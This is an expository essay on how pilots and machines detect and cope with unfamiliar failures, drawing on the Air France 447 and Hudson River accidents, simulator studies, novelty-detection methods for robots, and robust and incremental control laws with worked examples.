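Besides the warning, the crew had instruments showing a rapid loss of height with the nose up and the engines near full power, a combination that has few explanations other than a stall. They also had a procedure for unreliable speed readings. At a given weight and height, a particular nose angle and thrust setting produce a predictable speed, so a crew can fly safely by setting those two and ignoring the speed display. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed within the previous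 six months. The procedures covered this situation, so by the strict definition it was not unanticipated, but the crew never connected the procedure with what they were seeing.

Both pilots of flight 447 knew at once that something was wrong, but they failed to replace their first picture of the situation with a better one. BEA cites research in which people under heavy workload become insensitive to sounds, especially when a warning is rare and appears to contradict what they see. It also notes that designers who rely on a crew's reaction assume, among other things, that no other signal points to a different action. That assumption failed on flight 447 because the stall warning went silent in the deepest part of the stall.

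### US Airways 1549 and the cost of deciding

On 15 January 2009, less than two minutes after takeoff, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gives the aircraft's maximum altitude as 3,060 feet. The aircraft came down in the Hudson River a little over three minutes after reaching that altitude, and all 155 people on board survived.

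This crew's procedure did not fit their situation, because Airbus had written the checklist for the loss of both engines on the assumption that it would happen above 20,000 feet. The first officer, who had just finished his training, found the checklist immediately but had time for only the first of its three parts. He spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that were still burning fuel but were too badly damaged to recover. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose this under such pressure, and recommended equipping engines to show the crew whether they can still produce thrust. A machine with the right sensors ought to be better than a person at this part of learning what has changed.

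The investigators also tested whether the aircraft could have glided back to an airport. Pilots made 20 attempts in an Airbus engineering simulator, but the investigators discarded five because of poor data or malfunctions.

| Runway attempted | Valid attempts | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
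| Total | 15 | 8 |

These pilots knew what would happen and turned at once. A real crew has to recognise that both engines have failed and then decide what to do, for which the investigators allowed 35 seconds. The one attempt flown with that delay, towards runway 13, was unsuccessful.

One run is not enough to establish a success rate, but the flight's record shows why the delay matters so much. In the 40 seconds after its highest point, the aircraft descended from 3,060 feet to about 1,650, losing nearly half its altitude, though it turned some of that height into speed. A crew that kept flying straight would also have moved away from the runway. On such a flight, landing places can go out of reach while the pilot is comparing them, so the captain needed to consider which one he could still reach once he had decided.

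A machine that detected the loss of thrust in a second or two could have tried for the runway, an option the crew probably never had. It isn't clear that the machine should have tried. Even with no delay, the prepared pilots missed the runway in almost half their attempts, and a real miss would have meant coming down in or around a crowded city. The Flight Safety Foundation's account of the accident quotes the investigators' conclusion that the river offered the highest probability of survival.

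Skill was only part of the reason everyone lived. The NTSB attributed the success mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances", such as good visibility, calm water and nearby ferries, the first of which arrived within about four minutes. The aircraft also happened to carry overwater equipment that was not required for this flight.

The software also helped. In the last seconds the captain pulled his control stick all the way back, and the flight-control system weakened his command so that the wing would not stall. The copilot on flight 447 also kept pulling back, but his computers had turned off that protection when they lost reliable speed data. The captain was trying to soften a touchdown, while the copilot was in a confused climb, but the difference in stall protection partly explains why one flight ended in a celebrated landing and the other in a fatal stall.

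### Experiments on surprise and lost skills

Accidents combine surprise with fatigue, weather and damage, so they don't show the effect of surprise alone. Researchers can isolate that effect by giving pilots the same problem twice, once when they expect it and once when they don't.

*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies that pilots must practise regularly: a stall, an engine failure on take-off and wind shear, which is a sudden change of wind near the ground. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergencies came as they do in training, but when the same emergencies came without warning, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from one pilot to another. Casner and his colleagues suggested that pilots get plenty of practice at carrying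 out the response but little at recognising when they need it.

This fits flight 447 closely. A pilot who knows that a simulator session will include an exercise on unreliable airspeed readings doesn't have to work out that the readings are unreliable.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen, van Paassen and colleagues had twenty airline pilots recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when it surprised them. The pilots followed the standard recovery steps less closely when surprised, although they had practised them beforehand. Each pilot flew both versions, so differences in ability between pilots cannot explain the result.

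Both experiments probably understate the effect of surprise, because pilots in a research simulator suspect that something will go wrong and nobody's life is at risk. Both also tested problems that have a known solution, so they measure how surprise damages a trained response. The effect on a pilot who has to invent a response may be larger or smaller.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014) tested whether pilots forget how to fly because the autopilot does it for them. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out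 the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

The skills that fade are therefore the ones that unfamiliar situations demand most. If this result is general, airlines would gain more from keeping pilots mentally involved while the autopilot flies than from giving them extra hours of hand-flying. But sixteen pilots flying one type of aircraft are too few to settle such a policy, and the link between mind-wandering and weaker performance is a correlation. Causation could also run the other way, since pilots who are weaker at these tasks may find it harder to follow what the automation is doing. Weakness in these skills is also a problem whenever a machine hands control to a person who was not expecting it.

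### Why accidents give a distorted success rate

A success rate calculated from cases like these would mean very little, because nobody chose them at random.

People tend to remember the rescues, such as Sioux City and Baghdad, where crews flew using only thrust. Judging the technique from Baghdad alone would be far too optimistic. In an earlier and worse case, in 1985, Japan Air Lines flight 123 lost its hydraulics and most of its tail fin. The crew kept the Boeing 747 in the air for about half an hour, partly by varying the thrust, but it then hit a mountain, and 520 of the 524 people on board died.

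Accident files underrepresent crews that handle strange faults smoothly. An investigation usually begins because something went badly wrong, so a smoothly handled fault may leave only a line in a maintenance log. When BEA investigated Flight 447, it took the unusual step of also looking for flights that had survived the same trouble, and it compared crews' accounts of 17 events in similar conditions. Those crews found the situation hard to analyse and rarely used the unreliable-speed procedure. Many noticed the stall warning and thought it inconsistent with everything else. Some controlled the nose angle and thrust first.

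Of the 18 crews compared, only flight 447's lost the aircraft, even though several of the others were just as confused about the cause. This suggests that pilots can cope with blocked probes, and that a crew can survive a poor diagnosis if it keeps the aircraft steady in the meantime. But one in 18 isn't a fair loss rate, because it leaves out every crew that never reported its event and every flight on which the probes iced so briefly that the autopilot stayed connected.

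Automation creates a further bias because it tends to pass the hardest cases to people. Suppose aircraft meet 10,000 faults of some kind in a year. The autopilot handles 9,900 of them and loses one aircraft. It disconnects in the other 100, and the crews lose two. The crews' failure rate is 2% and the autopilot's is about 0.01%, so the crews look about 200 times worse. But the crews handled only the cases in which the autopilot disconnected, and it might have lost all 100 aircraft if it had stayed connected.

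The denominator of a fair rate would have to be every flight on which a defined kind of abnormal condition arose, however the flight ended. Analysts would need to search recorded flight data for these flights, since crews report only some of them. The numerator would be the flights on which the person or machine in charge lost control or made the danger clearly worse. Assessors should decide this without knowing how the flight ended, because pilots in Walmsley's experiments graded the same decision more harshly after a bad result. To compare people with machines, researchers would also have to match the cases for severity and count separately those in which control passed from one to the other.

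Even good recorders leave gaps in such a count. The one on flight 447 stored the speeds from the left-hand display and the standby instrument but not from the right-hand display, which was in front of the pilot flying. Analysts also need to know what to look for. They can count blocked probes because probes have iced often enough for the signs to be well known. They would find a chain of faults like the one that blanked the screens of Qantas flight 32 after it landed only if they already knew such a chain could happen.

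## How a machine can detect that conditions are unfamiliar

A machine detects a change by comparing its measurements with a standard, such as an equation that describes the aircraft without faults or a set of recordings from normal operation. The changes it misses depend largely on which standard its designers chose.

### Residual tests

If engineers have a good model of the plant, they can use a residual test. The software predicts the next measurement from the current measurement and the command, then subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement to get the residual. It divides the residual by the standard deviation expected from noise and squares the result. If the aircraft is healthy and the noise follows a bell curve, the squared number follows a chi-squared distribution, so a designer can look up the threshold that a healthy aircraft would exceed only once in 10,000 tests. For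 a single sensor, that threshold is about 15.

The damaged aircraft from the earlier example follows dp/dt = −2p + 5u + 1, but the model still uses dp/dt = −2p + 10u. The autopilot holds the wings level with the ailerons at u = −0.2. Over the next tenth of a second, the model predicts a change in roll rate of about 0.1 × 10 × (−0.2) = −0.2 radians per second, but the roll rate stays at zero, so the residual is 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the scaled residual is 4 and its square is 16, just enough to raise the alarm.

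For other aileron positions the residual is about 0.1 × (1 − 5u), which is zero at u = 0.2. At that position, the missing half of the ailerons' effect cancels the push from the lopsided wing, so the test detects no fault. If the damage had weakened the ailerons without adding a push, the test would not detect it until the ailerons moved. A residual test can therefore miss serious damage on a smooth, straight flight. Telling damage from a false reading also takes further evidence, as it did for the crew of Qantas flight 32.

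### False alarms and delay

Software that runs ten tests a second runs 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per test gives an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. Cutting that to one per 1,000 hours requires a rate of about 3 in 100 million per test, which means raising the threshold on the squared residual from 15 to about 31. These figures assume that the tests are independent. Real errors tend to persist from one test to the next, so false alarms would bunch into fewer, longer episodes.

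The higher threshold delays real alarms, and small faults suffer most. With independent bell-curve noise and a steady fault, the average delays are:

| Size of the fault's effect on the residual | Delay at 3.6 false alarms an hour | Delay at one per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the noise | 0.2 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 2 times the noise | 3.4 seconds | Nearly 9 minutes |

Averaging recovers much of this loss. If the software averages the ten residuals in each second, the noise shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 while the steady effect of the fault stays the same. The smaller fault is then 6.3 times the noise. A test once a second would catch it in the first full second almost nine times out of ten, with still only one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The gain would be smaller in real air, because gusts last longer than a tenth of a second. Averaging also dilutes a brief jolt.

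The very low rates are also hard to check. A designer can calculate a rate of 3 in 100 million from the bell curve, but confirming it would take thousands of flying hours, and real noise often has more extreme values than the curve predicts.

### Measuring turbulence

Much of the noise in such a test comes from the air, so a threshold that suits a calm day may set off the alarm constantly on a rough one. Aircraft can measure the turbulence themselves. In turbulent air, large swirls break into smaller ones until friction turns their energy into heat. Eddy dissipation rate (EDR), the standard measure of turbulence, is the cube root of the rate at which energy is turned into heat this way.

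The aircraft records its vertical acceleration many times a second, or calculates the vertical wind from its airspeed, the angle of its nose and the angle of the oncoming air. To infer gusts from acceleration, the software needs a model of how that type of aircraft responds to them at that weight and speed. It then finds the eddy dissipation rate (EDR) whose theoretical pattern of fast and slow fluctuations best fits the measured one. In theory, an EDR of 0.45 means that the vertical wind typically differs by about 3.5 metres per second between two points 100 metres apart, a distance an airliner covers in under half a second. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research developed an algorithm of this kind, which United, Delta and Southwest have used.

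According to Aireon, a company that sells aircraft-tracking data, the International Civil Aviation Organization classifies turbulence as light above 0.1, moderate from 0.2, severe from 0.45 and extreme from 0.7. These labels are conventions, and the European weather centre ECMWF calls forecast clear-air turbulence "strong to severe" above 0.3, a range that includes values the first scale calls moderate, such as 0.35. Different algorithms can also produce different values for the same turbulence. EUROCAE, a European standards body, aimed to publish a standard to harmonise the calculation in March 2026.

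Crews judge turbulence by how it moves their aircraft. SKYbrary's *Eddy Dissipation Rate (EDR)* (2024) notes that turbulence a Boeing 747 crew calls light may be moderate to severe for a small single-engine aircraft. A fair comparison of crews with instruments would therefore have to allow for the aircraft as well as for errors in when and where the crew reported the bumps. Instruments measure the air better than crews do, and they don't depend on a busy pilot finding time to make a radio call. IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects more than 51,000 automatic turbulence reports a day. But an instrument assesses less than a pilot does. If a wing were damaged, the model that converts bumps into gust estimates would be wrong, and the software might report rough air when the damage was causing the bumps.

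EDR gives no warning to the aircraft that measures it, because that aircraft is already in the turbulence. Ordinary weather radar scans ahead, but it detects echoes from rain and other precipitation, and clear-air turbulence contains almost nothing to reflect the signal. The crew of a following aircraft can still benefit if the first aircraft's measurement reaches them in time.

### Detectors trained on examples

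No short equation predicts the next camera image as one predicts roll rate, so robots often rely on detectors trained on examples.

One method trains several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point, then gives them all the same input in operation and measures how widely their outputs spread. Five networks predicting roll rate might give values between 0.48 and 0.52 on a familiar flight and between 0.1 and 0.9 on an unfamiliar one, because training made them agree only where there were data. The networks can also all make the same error, in which case the detector finds no disagreement, so adding more networks helps only if their errors differ. Robertson and Manghwani (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)*, point out that a network can be accurate in its training context and make bad errors with high confidence outside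 it.

Another approach measures how far a new input lies from the training data. A network first reduces each image to a list of numbers, called an embedding. The detector then calculates the distance from this embedding to the nearest cluster of embeddings from ordinary runs. A density method instead estimates how probable such an embedding would be in the training data. A reconstruction method trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, then treats a poor rebuild as a sign of novelty. Some networks also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well, so the method misses them.

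Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, give one network random weights and freeze it, then train a second network to copy its output on data from successful runs. The second network's output closely matches the first's on familiar inputs but usually not on others, so the gap between them measures novelty. Like the distance methods, this one works on embeddings. If the embedding leaves out a detail because it never mattered in training, the detector can't respond when that detail changes.

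### Conformal prediction

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold. Conformal prediction sets it without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Engineers record the highest score in each of, say, 50 successful runs and sort these 50 scores. For a false-alarm rate of at most 10% per run, they set the threshold at the 46th score from the bottom. If the next successful run comes from the same source as the 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order, and only 5 of those places are above the threshold.

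The method needs a lot of data to keep the false-alarm rate low. Ten recorded runs cannot support a finite threshold for any rate below 1 in 11, and a rate of one in 1,000 flights needs at least 999 recorded flights.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old and new runs could swap places without changing the probabilities. A novel situation breaks this assumption. The calculation limits how often the detector raises false alarms in ordinary conditions, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. When Römer and his colleagues included altered conditions in their tests, even the thresholds with a formal guarantee missed the intended false-alarm rate.

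### What no detector can guarantee

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an algorithm can be guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar data when it trains only on familiar examples and is then tested on a mixture of both. Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its family of detectors can achieve as the number of training examples grows. The same algorithm must do so for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in the class under study.

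Provably, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar conditions, because the two can overlap. If a gust and a damaged wing can both produce the same reading, a detector that flags it raises false alarms on healthy flights, and one that ignores it misses damage. The best compromise depends on how common each cause is, which can't be determined from familiar data alone.

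Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can still be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues show that this happens when the family of detectors has limited complexity but can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. A finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the unfamiliar cases may lie inside them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result by showing that separation alone is insufficient even with no limit on the family of detectors and when the number of examples needed can vary from case to case.

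Their positive result covers the case where every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can draw a ball of that radius around each training example and flag whatever falls outside all the balls. With enough examples, the balls cover almost all familiar inputs, and no unfamiliar input can fall inside one. A photograph of a different kind of object in a different style may satisfy this condition, but gradual damage does not, because a wing that has lost 1% of its area behaves almost like a whole one.

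These theorems concern guaranteed detection of every unfamiliar input in a class, using only familiar data. A designer who knows the physics or has recordings of some failures has more information than the theorems assume, and a detector without a guarantee may still catch most of the unfamiliar conditions that actually occur. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, advises against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

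### Predicting robot failures

Researchers can gather better statistics from robots than from aircraft, because they can let robots fail hundreds of times. Römer and his colleagues built FIPER for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. It combines the novelty score from the two networks with a measure of the controller's uncertainty. At each step the controller generates a batch of possible next movements. Uncertainty is high when these scatter, and lower when they fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. FIPER adds up each score separately over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high.

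The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, changing details such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of a chair.

| Task | Test runs | Failures detected | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
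| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

On average, FIPER caught 92% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes. The alarms came early in the run, but the researchers measured the times in the last column from the start of the run rather than back from the moment the task became hopeless, so they are not quite lead times. The researchers also chose the threshold type and the number of recent steps that scored best on these same tasks, which probably inflates the scores of both FIPER and the competing methods.

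As expected from the arithmetic, stricter thresholds reduced false alarms but also missed more failures. One of them cut false alarms to 16%, but detection fell to 72% and the average alarm came at 47% of the longest run. When either score alone could raise the alarm, FIPER caught nearly every failure, but with two of the three threshold types it also flagged more than 80% of the successful runs.

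*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that follow spoken-style instructions, using a failure detector that reads the controller's internal state. A threshold set in clean conditions became unreliable with clutter, new objects or reworded commands. Adding deliberately altered runs to the detector's training and calibration data improved it in all four comparisons. On one real robot, however, its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, was 0.54. Always guessing "failure" would have scored 0.73, since most runs failed. The altered runs also cover only kinds of change that were anticipated, so the improvement is weaker evidence about changes that nobody thought to include.

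A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by repeating a movement that achieves nothing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that checks whether successive plans agree and also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to assess whether the task is progressing. Römer and his colleagues object that such a model can detect an error only once it is visible. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to detect errors earlier by predicting the result of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

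### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

FIPER's test runs show that novelty and failure are only loosely connected. The robot sorted the blocks successfully in 57% of runs under altered conditions. In another task, it failed to push the T-shaped object into place in 60% of runs, even though conditions were familiar. A perfect novelty detector would have raised a false alarm in most of the altered sorting runs and missed all the failures in familiar conditions. One rival detector, which measured only the distance from familiar embeddings, caught 99% of failures across the five tasks but also flagged 76% of successful runs.

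In the rope task, the researchers sometimes twisted the rope about its own length, which changed how it bent but left it looking familiar in the first images. The difference appeared only after the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back. Similarly, a weakness in an aircraft can stay hidden until a manoeuvre loads the damaged part.

Designers can instead train a detector to recognise danger directly. Robertson and Manghwani crashed a simulated quadcopter many times, grouped the states that led to crashes, and used them to train a monitor that separates safe flight from unsafe flight. Such a monitor can ignore states that are unfamiliar but harmless, and can raise an alarm in a familiar state that usually leads to a crash. Another controller then takes over. But the monitor is trained only on dangers that the simulator can produce. Robertson and Manghwani recognised that a real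 vehicle might fail in entirely different ways, and their project ended before they could test how well the learning transferred.

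## Robust control: staying stable without learning what changed

Robust control can keep a damaged aircraft stable without detecting the damage. The designer chooses a set of possible plants in advance, such as every aircraft whose ailerons keep between half and all of their normal effect, and looks for one fixed control law that keeps every plant in the set stable. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese point out in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that this treats every model in the set as a possible description of the real plant, so the design is overcautious if some of them could never occur.

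Because the law never changes, it works from the first moment of damage, whereas an adaptive controller needs time to adjust its gains.

### Fixed gains on the damaged aircraft

In the roll example, the fixed law is u = −0.4p + 0.6r, where *r* is the commanded roll rate, and the damaged aircraft obeys dp/dt = −2p + 5u + 1. Together they give

dp/dt = −4p + 3r + 1

The aircraft is still stable, because the term −4p opposes any roll, but its roll rate now settles at p = 0.75r + 0.25. If the pilot commands no roll, the aircraft still rolls at 0.25 radians per second, or about 14 degrees per second, and is on its side in just over six seconds. The pilot can stop the roll by commanding about −0.33 radians per second, so the aircraft is flyable but handles badly.

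The stronger feedback law u = −1.2p + 1.4r halves the damaged aircraft's error. The damaged aircraft now obeys dp/dt = −8p + 7r + 1 and settles at 0.875r + 0.125, while the undamaged one still settles at exactly the commanded rate.

The price is a smaller delay margin, the extra time delay that a control loop can bear before it becomes unstable. Suppose the feedback acts on the roll rate as it was τ seconds ago. On the undamaged aircraft with the stronger gains, the feedback part of the equation becomes

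dp/dt = −2p(t) − 12p(t − τ)

At the edge of instability, the roll rate oscillates at a steady frequency ω. This requires ω² + 2² = 12², so ω is about 11.8 radians per second, and the critical delay is (π − arctan(ω/2))/ω, or about 0.15 seconds. With the original gains, 4 replaces 12 and the critical delay is about 0.60 seconds.

| | Original gains (0.4 and 0.6) | Stronger gains (1.2 and 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
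| Roll rate after damage | 0.75r + 0.25 | 0.875r + 0.125 |
| Uncommanded roll after damage | 14 degrees a second | 7 degrees a second |
| Delay margin before damage | 0.60 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Aileron effect at which stability is lost (normally 10) | −5 | −1.7 |

A margin of 0.15 seconds is uncomfortably small. In *Design and flight testing of incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion based control laws*, Grondman, Looye and colleagues (2018) measured delays on a Cessna Citation II research jet of 90 milliseconds in the roll-rate signal and about 40 milliseconds in the actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces. Those two delays alone would use up about 130 of the 150 milliseconds.

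The last row of the table concerns control reversal, in which moving the ailerons rolls the aircraft the wrong way. This can happen at high speed if the force on an aileron twists a flexible wing. If the ailerons' effect is *b*, the original law gives a total damping of 2 + 0.4b, which reaches zero at b = −5. A stronger reversal makes any roll grow. With the stronger gains, damping reaches zero at about b = −1.7, because they move the ailerons further in what is now the wrong direction.

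A stability guarantee alone does not ensure that an aircraft is usable. At b = −2, the original law makes the undamaged wing configuration settle at p = −r, so the aircraft rolls at the commanded rate but in the opposite direction.

In a related problem, Dahleh and his colleagues ask students whether one controller can stabilise a plant that has no damping of its own and whose control effect may be either positive or negative. No fixed linear controller can, because feedback that opposes the motion in one case amplifies it in the other.

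### The small-gain condition

For one unknown number, a designer can work out the limits directly. Real modelling errors also vary with frequency, since a model may describe slow movements well and fast vibrations badly. A common way to allow for this is multiplicative uncertainty, which writes the real plant as

P = P₀(1 + WΔ)

If the nominal loop (the one containing P₀) is stable, every plant in this set is also stable under the same controller, provided that

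|W(jω) × P₀(jω)K(jω) / (1 + P₀(jω)K(jω))| < 1 at every frequency ω

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P is the real plant and P₀ the nominal one, which is the designer's best model.
- K is the feedback part of the controller, which is 0.4 in the roll example.
- ω is the frequency of a steady back-and-forth motion, in radians per second. The symbol j is the square root of −1, which lets one number record both the size and the timing of a response.
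- W gives the largest modelling error at each frequency, as a fraction of the nominal response.
- Δ is the unknown part of the error. It can be any stable response whose size never exceeds 1.

The fraction measures how strongly the nominal loop reacts to a small unexpected signal at the ailerons. Multiplying it by W gives the largest signal that the modelling error can feed back into the loop. If this is always smaller than the original signal, the disturbance shrinks with each pass and dies out, which is why engineers call this a small-gain condition. Dahleh and colleagues use the same idea for plants with several controls and several measurements.

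For the undamaged aircraft with the original gains, the fraction is 4/(6 + jω). It is largest at zero frequency, where it equals 2/3, so W can be anything below 1.5. The guarantee therefore covers any aileron effect between −5 and 25. The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is lower than necessary, since this simple loop stays stable however strong the ailerons become. For a pure delay, the condition guarantees stability up to about 0.54 seconds, although the true limit is 0.60. The guaranteed limit is lower because the condition uses the size of the modelling error and ignores its timing.

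A designer can also get the set wrong. Dahleh and his colleagues give the example of a motor that turns a flexible beam. They first model the beam as rigid and design a controller that moves it to a new position in a fraction of a second. When they add the beam's bending to the model, the same controller makes the system unstable. Checking the condition would have revealed this, because the design violates it at frequencies between 3 and 70 radians per second.

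The second controller satisfies the condition, but the equations make it exactly 1,000 times slower than the first. Robustness does require a slower controller here, but slowing the first design about fiftyfold would have been enough to satisfy the condition.

### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers also have to aim for robustness explicitly, because a controller that is optimal for its model may fail when the model is slightly wrong. By the 1970s they could calculate the gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. If such a controller measures everything relevant about the plant's motion, it has generous safety margins. It stays stable if the strength of its feedback falls to just over half the intended value or rises by any amount, and it tolerates a lag of up to a sixth of a cycle.

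Few vehicles measure everything the controller needs, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing quantities by combining noisy measurements with a model. They call the controller and filter together a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this regulator has no guaranteed safety margins.

The proof is a single counterexample. Let *m* be the real effect of the control divided by the effect assumed in the filter, so that m = 1 if the model is right. For Doyle's plant, stability requires both

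1 + (1 − m)df > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

Here *d* grows with the strength of the disturbances the designer assumes, and *f* grows with the penalty on errors. If both are 10, the loop becomes unstable when the control is 1% stronger than modelled or 8% weaker. Larger values narrow the stable range further and can make it arbitrarily small.

In this example, assuming larger disturbances or putting less weight on control effort makes the margins worse, although designers often made these changes to get a less sensitive controller.

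The counterexample shows that an optimal LQG regulator can be fragile, but not that LQG regulators usually are. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design. Later methods made robustness part of the design problem. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, reviewed techniques for plants with several separate uncertainties, such as an unknown aileron effect together with an unmodelled vibration. These techniques rely on the structured singular value, which accounts for where each uncertainty enters the loop. A test that lumps the uncertainties together has to allow for combinations that could never occur.

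### Replacing the model with a measurement

Another way to reduce the effect of modelling errors is to use less of the model. Ordinary dynamic inversion starts from a desired acceleration and solves the model for the control movement that should produce it. In the roll example, if the desired acceleration is ν = 6(r − p), solving dp/dt = −2p + 10u for the aileron movement u gives u = (ν + 2p)/10 = −0.4p + 0.6r. This is the original law, which was therefore a dynamic inversion. It performs poorly after the damage because it is derived from an equation that no longer holds.

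Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) replaces most of that equation with a measurement. The controller measures the current roll acceleration, *a*, and changes the existing aileron deflection by

Δu = (ν − a)/10

The measured acceleration already includes the natural damping and the push from the lopsided wing, so the only part of the model that remains is the 10, which engineers call the control effectiveness.

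Suppose the controller makes this correction 100 times a second, with perfect sensors and ailerons that move instantly. The aircraft is flying level when the damage occurs, so the desired acceleration is 0, but the measured acceleration is 1. The first correction moves the ailerons by −0.1 radians. Since their real effectiveness is now 5, this removes only half of the unwanted acceleration, and the next correction removes half of the remainder. After five corrections, which take a twentieth of a second, only about 3% is left. The ailerons are then close to −0.2 radians, the deflection that holds this aircraft level. The roll rate has reached only about 1 degree a second, which the controller then removes.

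An integral term, which keeps adding correction while an error remains, would also remove the ordinary law's steady error. Grondman and colleagues observe that INDI's accumulated corrections have much the same effect. When they tuned both methods for the Citation, their software set the integral gain for bank angle to about 7 under ordinary inversion and only 1.3 under INDI.

INDI can be less robust than the original law when the controls reverse slightly. If the real effectiveness is *b*, each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *b*/10, so the error shrinks when *b* is between 0 and 20 but grows at every step when *b* is even slightly negative. The original fixed gains stay stable under such a reversal, although the aircraft then rolls the wrong way.

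Timing is also critical. Grondman and his colleagues calculated angular acceleration from the roll, pitch and yaw rates, which arrived late and needed filtering. The measured surface positions arrived almost at once. The team had to apply the same delay and filtering to the position signals so that the controller compared each acceleration with the deflection that had produced it.

The method also assumes that a control's effect stays nearly constant during each correction. *Cascaded Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Control for MAV Disturbance Rejection* (2017) notes that a small drone can violate this assumption. The effect of rolling on its vertical acceleration can change sign with the roll angle, so a sudden demand for a large sideways acceleration may produce a different acceleration from the one demanded. The paper proposes solving the full nonlinear equation for each correction,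 while still taking the unknown air forces from measurements. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026) extends INDI to vehicles that descend on engine thrust, but it still assumes that the equation linking the controls to the resulting motion has a solution.

### Flight tests on a jet and on damaged drones

Grondman and his colleagues tested INDI on their Citation, originally an eight-passenger business jet, in three flights over five days. They also flew ordinary dynamic inversion for comparison. They describe the tests as the first successful demonstration of INDI on an aircraft certified under the European rules for large aeroplanes.

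Both methods followed roll commands with overshoots of only about 1 degree. The researchers simulated engine failures with unequal thrust, and INDI compensated smoothly, even when they reversed the imbalance. The pilot also used INDI on an instrument approach down to 2,000 feet. The control surfaces moved less for a given command than the researchers had estimated, but this small, unplanned modelling error only made the aircraft respond a little more gently.

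The experimental system controlled pitch through the aircraft's old autopilot, whose motors could not pitch the aircraft at even 1 degree per second. Pilots overshot their targets, and the researchers never completed a satisfactory series of pitch tests. *A Variable Stability In-Flight Simulation System using Incremental Non-Linear Dynamic Inversion*, which used INDI to make a Citation II respond like a different aircraft, was limited to the same kind of autopilot-based actuators.

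The flight results do not prove that INDI "clearly outperforms" ordinary inversion, despite the claim in the paper's abstract. Ordinary inversion oscillated slightly during a simulated engine failure, but its more conservative settings may have caused this, and according to the paper's conclusion both controllers cancelled the aircraft's dynamics well. Simulations with deliberately wrong models provide better evidence for INDI. In one, ordinary inversion let the bank angle drift by up to 1.4 degrees while the aircraft flew slightly sideways, and INDI varied much less from model to model.

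The researchers' choice of models also shows how designers arrive at a set. They allowed errors of up to 30% in the figures for roll and yaw, then reduced this to 20% for the turning effects because they couldn't find a satisfactory design for ordinary inversion with the wider range. Losing half the ailerons' effect would be well outside either range. INDI might still handle it, but these design checks would not have shown that.

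Quadrotors are a harsher test because they have no spare rotors. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Nonlinear Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadrotor*, flew a 0.41-kilogram drone in a wind tunnel with two opposite rotors removed. The remaining two turn in the same direction, so nothing balances their twisting effect and the drone spins at a calculated rate of about four turns a second. The controller therefore leaves heading uncontrolled and regulates height and the direction of thrust.

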